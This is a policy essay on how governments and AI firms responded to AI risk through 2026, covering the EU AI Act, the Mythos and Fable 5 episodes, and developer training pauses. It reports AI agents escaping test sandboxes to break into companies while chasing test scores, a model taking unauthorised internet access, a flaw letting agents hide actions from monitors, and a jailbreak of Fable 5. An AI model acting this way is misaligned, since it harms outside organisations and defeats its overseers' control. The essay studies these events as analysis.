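Some writers expect national-security agencies to take charge of AI regardless of what anyone advises. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) treats government control of the most advanced AI as nearly certain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects great powers to deter each other from building destabilising systems by threatening to sabotage them. The reasoning behind both is that AI will become powerful enough to decide the military balance, and security agencies will step in because no state will leave such power to private firms or foreign rivals.

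If this is right, Muehlhauser's second premise will come true late, when states see a danger to themselves and act forcefully. They may not act safely, however.

Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, thinks the prediction deserves far less confidence. In March 2025, when he was writing, AI made up a tiny share of the American defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. Trump had just presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing for OpenAI, and talked almost entirely about civilian uses. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI firms more like car makers than arms manufacturers.

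Leicht also gives reasons why the government might continue to leave AI development to private firms. Private investors were already paying for progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb, which might never have existed without public money. Competition between American firms seemed to be working. A takeover would be expensive, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out.

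People who predict a takeover may also benefit from one. A leading AI company that works closely with the military is hard for a start-up to displace, a defence contractor gains customers, and a safety advocate can get a more sympathetic hearing from Republicans. As more organisations adapt to the expected change, they help bring it about. Leicht fears that a takeover would be hard to reverse, hide important decisions from voters and outside experts, weaken the competition that put American firms ahead, and make war and reckless racing more likely.

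Events later in 2025 supported Leicht on the scale of military involvement. Kraus reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won defence contracts worth up to $200 million. The contracts total at most $800 million, less than 0.2 percent of the sum announced for Stargate. Leicht's evidence is less informative about the longer run. Secret programmes would leave few public traces, and he accepts that an external shock could overcome all the obstacles he lists. The official response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tested that possibility in 2026.

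### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is harder to reconcile with the claim that governments act on AI risk only when they feel threatened themselves. The Act imposed legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, before any of those models had seriously harmed European leaders.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, with strict rules for screening job applicants, for example, but not for filtering spam. The draft barely addressed models that might do both jobs and thousands of others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out this gap in August 2021, according to Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules, so he has a reason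 to stress its foresight, but the drafts of the Council, which represents the member governments, support his dates. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose systems and France's then added a section to cover them.

MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* notes that national governments adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. They had negotiated it before the public had heard of the product. The position extended some duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for the Commission to decide later, and a developer could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the work in the European Parliament with Brando Benifei, called this kicking the can down the road.

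ChatGPT made stricter rules much easier to pass. Tudorache told the news agency AP in 2023 that if anyone still doubted whether general-purpose systems needed rules, "the doubt was quickly vanished". The closest thing to an incident was a privacy breach that led Italy to ban ChatGPT briefly.

In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), twelve members of the Parliament from several parties said AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected. They feared a widening gap between its development and people's ability to steer it. They shared some of the concerns in a recent open letter calling for a six-month pause, but rejected its more "alarmist" statements. They wrote about protecting the public's health, safety and rights, and did not mention any danger to themselves.

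In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require every developer of a foundation model, a large model that other products build on, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. France, Germany and Italy then opposed this and wanted a code of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. They argued that the danger lay in how people used AI rather than in the models. When negotiators reached a deal that December, Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have won.

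The deal was narrower than the Parliament's text, though. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. Only those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the most concrete of several criteria. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will pass the threshold in about 30 days:

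10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model does not in fact pose the risk.

Measured by money, staff and binding rules, AI risk was a priority for the European Union. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, and by July 2026 its AI Office employed more than 125 people. The rules also survived the change of mood in Paris. Laws are hard to undo once an institution exists to run them. Towns kept workhouses open, for example, even after learning that they would never pay for themselves.

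Expert networks and moral concern explain where the rules came from better than fear for oneself does. Campaigners had identified the gap before most politicians had heard of these models. Palaskas's preliminary findings in *General-Purpose AI regulation*, based on documents, a survey and interviews, are that members of the Parliament drew on advice from civil society and on their own earlier resolutions about digital ethics. Economic fairness mattered as well. *A law for foundation models* argues that regulating these models would make competition fairer, and a small firm that builds on someone else's model can hardly meet safety rules if it knows nothing about how the model was made.

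The members may well have worried that they would look foolish if they passed a law that ignored ChatGPT. A defender of the claim could count that as feeling threatened, but the danger would be embarrassment rather than AI risk.

The better defence is that the rules required little sacrifice from the legislators. Most of the companies that would have to comply were American, so the Parliament was mainly committing other people's money. France, which had a promising company of its own, became one of the strongest opponents. The Act is therefore an imperfect counterexample, because the claim is about commitments that require sacrifice. It does show that politicians can bind AI developers without fearing for their own safety, at least when most of the developers are in another country.

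## Official responses to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The European Parliament had legislated against dangers that were still mostly hypothetical. Governments faced a more definite danger on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and warned that other developers would soon have similar models.

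Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the delay. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

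### The bank meeting and the response abroad

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. According to people familiar with the meeting, Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. Regulators classify all these banks as systemically important, meaning the stability of the global financial system depends on them.

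The Federal Reserve declined to comment on the meeting. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News on 10 April that there was "definitely a sense of urgency", and that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic instead said in its announcement that it had decided on its own to delay the release until it had better safeguards.

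The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks the same day. European Central Bank supervisors gathered information about the model and planned to ask banks how well prepared they were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). They planned to ask through their regular contacts with bank staff. Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026) reported that, unlike the Americans, they had not scheduled a special meeting with top management.

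German banks discussed the risks of Mythos with their central bank and with BaFin, the financial regulator. BaFin told firms to be ready to fix newly discovered flaws quickly, as The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports. Australia's securities regulator said it was "closely monitoring" events and expected firms to "be on the front foot", according to The Next Web (2026).

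In Britain, a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", as Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports. The Bank's governor nevertheless asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) says Anthropic agreed. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in a joint statement that the best models' cyber capabilities already surpassed those of a skilled human practitioner. The statement, published by the FCA (2026), advises firms to consider automated defences that can work as fast as an AI-driven attack. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) notes that the statement introduced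 no new regulatory requirements.

### A threat with named victims and a remedy

The bank meeting closely fits the claim about threats. Bessent and Powell are supposed to protect the stability of the banks that were at risk. The harm also seemed near, since Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within 18 months. Patching was a familiar remedy, and Glasswing gave some defenders a head start. De Swaan's condition of responsibility, which Reis found missing in Brazil, was easy to meet because the Federal Reserve already supervises banks.

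The officials called the private meeting before the press knew about it, so they were probably not trying to impress voters. This is some evidence that they meant what they said. There are also signs that the administration saw a threat to its hold on office. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released*, reported that the White House wanted to avoid "political repercussions" from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. Its sources, people in the technology industry and the administration, also said that officials were considering whether the new models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

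Yet contact with experts explains better than exposure why American officials reacted more urgently than Europeans. Anthropic had discussed the model with American officials before announcing it. If exposure alone determined the response, European supervisors should have reacted at least as strongly. European banks depend on much of the same software, and they had less access to the model for finding flaws in it, since all eleven launch partners were based in the United States. By early May the European Union was in contact with Anthropic about getting its banks tested for flaws, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

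Europe's bankers may also have been more worried than they admitted. Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren't Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) reports that Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank and of Germany's banking association, said Mythos was no cause for panic. He had a reason to sound calm, because a banker who sounds alarmed can alarm his depositors. Hamburg's doctors had a similar reason to speak of isolated cases of cholera in 1892. Sergio Ermotti, who runs the Swiss bank UBS, told investors that the problem would require "a lot of investments and resources", according to S&P Global.

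Patching proved slower than the announcement suggested. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. It had separately reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which covers flaws of every severity, showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Anthropic said that many more patches were on the way and that it had probably missed some patches in its count. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked it to send reports more slowly.

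Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This figure is not strictly comparable with the open-source one, because outside maintainers have to receive, check and act on a report from a stranger. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Banks that share open-source software face the same free-rider problem that delayed the sewers.

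### What governments committed

At the end of April, in its first known intervention after the bank meeting, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing, which would have made the remedy available to 120 companies instead of about 50. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users as well, which the company denied. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. In early June Anthropic did expand the project, by about 150 organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

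On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release. This was a sharp change, because President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order when he returned to office. The next day Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models. Mythos was probably not the only cause. According to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), a related plan for testing the AI used by government was under way before Mythos appeared. Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) says that public anxiety about jobs, energy costs and mental health also influenced the White House.

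Trump invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch him sign an order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he cancelled the ceremony after a few last-minute calls, even though the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority. The law firm Jones Walker says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, conveyed Silicon Valley's objections by phone. Trump's explanation was that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. Six weeks after the bank meeting, the fear of losing to a rival, which had helped turn governments away from safety in 2025, could still stop even a voluntary measure.

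He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main concession was that companies would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days, rather than the draft's 90, before giving it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains several commitments beyond speeches and meetings, although few of them bind AI developers. The main measures of the spring were these:

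| Measure | What it committed | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for CAISI, 5 May | Voluntary testing | AI developers |
| British joint statement, 15 May | Guidance on existing rules | Financial firms |
| Cyber defence of government systems, 2 June | Binding directives for civilian agencies | Federal agencies |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws, 2 June | Official staff time and voluntary industry help | Agencies, AI firms and infrastructure operators |
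| Recruitment of cybersecurity specialists, 2 June | Wider hiring, with no number given | Federal government |
| Access before release, 2 June | Up to 30 days, voluntary | AI developers |
| Export controls on two models, 12 June | A binding licence requirement, withdrawn after 18 days | Anthropic |

The order includes no new money. Trump told officials to look for available funds in existing grant programmes and made the rest subject to what Congress had already provided. He also ruled out using the section on new models to create a compulsory licence. Just Security notes that the arrangement depends on the industry cooperating voluntarily.

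A day later Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a letter to Bessent that the Treasury and the bank regulators had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to the model (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They had not changed their plans to reduce supervision. The administration had already cut nearly a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks and other firms find weaknesses in their systems.

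Warren also objected to a proposed rule that would let examiners act against a bank's "unsafe or unsound" practices only if they could show that a practice was likely to cause material financial harm. A plausible danger would no longer be enough. That standard would be hard to meet for a software flaw that nobody has yet exploited. She asked eight questions, including whether the Treasury had assessed the effect of the CISA cuts and what it had done to protect banks from previously unknown flaws.

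Warren opposes the administration, and she doesn't mention in her letter the order Trump had signed the day before. But that order strengthens her point about CISA, because Trump gave much of the new work to the agency he had cut. Bessent and Powell clearly gave the danger their attention. If they had also made it a priority, there would probably have been more bank examiners or a delay to the proposed rule.

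### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, released to the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

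Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, although Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown.

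Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported, in an article News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the danger but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic similarly complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details.

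The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Bessent and other senior officials about this before Lutnick sent his letter. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

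Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and reproduce the demonstration. If so, Chinese intelligence could have had this particular ability without Fable 5. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials might also have worried that a narrow way around the safeguards would lead to a broader one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick.

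A political quarrel is another possible explanation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. An export control expert also said that Lutnick's department had never before used the power he was relying on, and other experts doubted that this power covered models people use remotely. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required.

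But how the suspension ended suggests that security was at least part of the reason for it. Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which the company says blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

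Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks". Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. None of the published terms required Anthropic to make concessions on surveillance or weapons.

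If Lutnick meant what he wrote, he restricted a product because he feared a danger to the state, and the suspension supports the claim. His letter is weaker evidence of motive than a private memo would be, because the law he invoked requires a national security reason. The suspension is also weak evidence of his willingness to make sacrifices, because Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost, much as American companies bore most of the cost of Europe's AI Act.

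### Whether officials relied on Anthropic's account

A company that announces a model too dangerous to release gets a lot of free publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and accuses the press of repeating Anthropic's claims without checking them. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withheld details while almost none of the flaws had been patched.

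Outside evidence supports Anthropic on some points. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, according to Anthropic's May update. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

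Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, also checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated as serious, and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious. Mythos was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but more than a third of its serious ratings were wrong. Anthropic chose which of these results to publish. Patrick Garrity (2026), who tracks software flaws for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its public list of flaws from 22 May until the project was almost five months old.

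Most of this evidence was not available when Bessent and Powell called the banks together on the day of the announcement. They may have had classified information, but the public record suggests they relied heavily on what Anthropic had told the government. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, says the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected Anthropic's talks with officials.

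The objection is therefore strong for April, but it doesn't explain what happened in June, when Anthropic insisted that Fable 5 was safe to sell and Lutnick restricted it anyway, based on another company's report. By then officials were willing to act against the developer's advice, although they still relied on a technology company for the finding.

The objection also does not refute the claim about threats, because that claim concerns what decision-makers believe. An official who acts because a company has exaggerated a danger is still acting out of fear. But the objection does mean that AI companies can influence which dangers officials notice, much as health campaigners influenced which diseases donors thought urgent. Anthropic warned governments about criminals and hostile states, and also told them that the new capabilities were another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive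 lead" in AI. This language of securitisation encourages officials to want both safer models and faster progress.

### Hacking and loss of control

The officials' orders addressed hacking but not loss of control. In the June order, Trump told the director of the NSA to decide which models the government should examine before release, based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not meet this criterion. The order does not mention loss of control. Its closest passage directs prosecutors to pursue people who break into computers using AI agents, which act with software tools over many steps. The passage does not cover an agent that breaks in without being told to.

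Warren's eight questions and the British joint statement have the same limit, which is less surprising because bank regulators have no particular duty to stop AI systems from escaping human control. Trump's order is a better test, since it covers frontier models in general and involves many parts of the government. But it came before the summer's break-ins by AI agents, so the officials who drafted it had less reason than later officials to think about AI systems escaping control.

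Self-interest alone cannot explain the gap, because loss of control would endanger officials too. For the cyber threat, banks knew how to patch software, existing agencies were responsible for defence, and Anthropic had given a rough date for the danger. For loss of control, officials had no comparable remedy that most experts trusted, and the order made no agency responsible for finding one. Officials may have held back because they saw no remedy or because they did not believe the danger was real. Either explanation is consistent with the claim, so the gap supports it only weakly until somebody establishes which is correct.

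Some of the new measures could still help reduce the risk of losing control of AI. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. Government testers could use that access to study how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

Most of the spring's measures for AI models control who may use a finished model and do little about what a model might do while its developer is still training and testing it. Under the June order, the government gets access to a model no more than 30 days before the developer shares it with its chosen partners. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws for several weeks before it told the public the model existed.

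## AI developers' pauses and safety commitments in 2026

Under the June order, American officials see a new model only when its developer has almost finished it. The companies still decide what to train and whether to stop when training goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work more than once in 2026, which slowed them down or lost them revenue. These pauses are therefore a direct test of whether developers accept sacrifices only when they feel threatened.

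### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

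One Anthropic executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that the company also argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other developers matched them, because Anthropic falling behind would be bad for safety. The publication Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

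Anthropic dropped the promise most likely to stop its work but kept most of the policy. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. The company added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remained when the company revised the policy again in July.

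If competition decides what developers do, we should expect them to drop the safeguards that slow them down and keep the others, as happened here. This is also a case in which people who said they saw a grave threat did not make it a priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so if he meant it, he already had a reason to fear for his own life.

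However, he may have lacked an efficacy belief. A pause by one company does little to protect its managers if rivals carry on, and the managers might reasonably conclude that pausing would only put a less careful company ahead. In de Swaan's terms, they would be concerned but resigned.

### Break-ins by AI agents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before the disclosure. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack either company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI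 models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. In early August, it emerged that Meta's Muse model had entered another company's systems during a test. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had done the same to three companies in May.

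Four developers had similar incidents within a few months, so their responses can be compared. OpenAI had the most serious incident and stopped the most work, while Anthropic stopped less. KTVU's list of incidents and responses includes no pause by Google, which disclosed its break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google's agents had entered as many organisations as Anthropic first reported for its own agents, so the number of victims cannot explain why Anthropic responded more openly.

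The heads of the two companies also described the summer's events in personal terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. His statement is unusually direct evidence that a decision-maker felt threatened before acting, although he made it publicly and after the decision.

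### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had paused some of its training by the end of July. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

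A smaller incident in September led to a wider pause. One of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. After containing it, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Towards the end of that pause, it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

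OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had barred its research systems from the internet and set teams of agents to break out of them. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before resuming, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

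Anthropic announced the longest training delay at the end of November. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive set out steps to slow development, including delaying the pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

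| When in 2026 | What the company held back | How long | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude during tests |
| September | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access |
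| From 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| From November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Reports of these pauses don't include a dollar cost, so the best available measure of their impact is time lost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half of it, and an 11-day pause could use up about an eighth.

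The real losses were probably smaller. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's engineers also spent their 11 days on repairs they would have had to make eventually. But idle time is expensive for a company with large fixed costs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of Anthropic's share prospectus, notes that much of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed.

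### The danger to the companies

OpenAI's agents put its own interests at risk, as well as other people's computers. A company whose systems an agent has entered can sue or take its business elsewhere, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House event with other AI executives. Any of these pressures could have prompted a pause even if nobody at OpenAI worried about loss of control.

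OpenAI may also have shelved the release as ordinary quality control. A business that uses an agent to tidy its accounts doesn't want it opening files without permission. Releasing it would have put OpenAI's customers and reputation at risk, as well as the public. The decision is therefore consistent with the claim that developers act only when they feel threatened themselves, but it doesn't show which danger mattered most.

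Anthropic's main exposure came through its share listing. It filed its prospectus on 26 October, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages concern risks to investors. SpaceX, whose chief executive Elon Musk also runs a competing AI business, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to such risks. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. It also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models had caused no harm.

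That warning describes how the companies depend on one another. Anthropic's shareholders could lose money because of an accident at OpenAI, just as Hamburg's merchants could lose trade because of an infected water supply. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want careful rivals, and it helps explain why Amodei responded so strongly to an attack by a competitor's agents.

But a prospectus is poor evidence of what managers fear, because American companies disclose possible dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor, Jay Ritter, saying that long lists are common. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everybody else. The law requires a prospectus to cover risks to investors, so this focus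 does not show that the managers care only about investors.

The November delay is the best candidate for a sacrifice that a developer made without feeling threatened, because Amodei says no actual or suspected incident caused it. But he had written in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The delay also gave Anthropic time to protect its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft. Stolen weights could help criminals or a hostile state, but the weights are also the company's most valuable property.

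Anthropic's attitude to that kind of protection changed during the year. GovAI explains that in February the company reclassified a demanding security standard as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it would not necessarily meet alone. By November it was willing to lose six weeks to improve its security. In between, its models had become more capable, its agents had broken into other organisations, and it had sold shares to the public. Each of these made a failure more dangerous to the company, and they happened too close together to separate their effects.

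### Why the companies ask for coordination

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a higher count, which included senior executives, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

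The signers wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but they did not ask their own employers to do so. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the same terms, and support of this kind requires almost nothing of a company. In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says only that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

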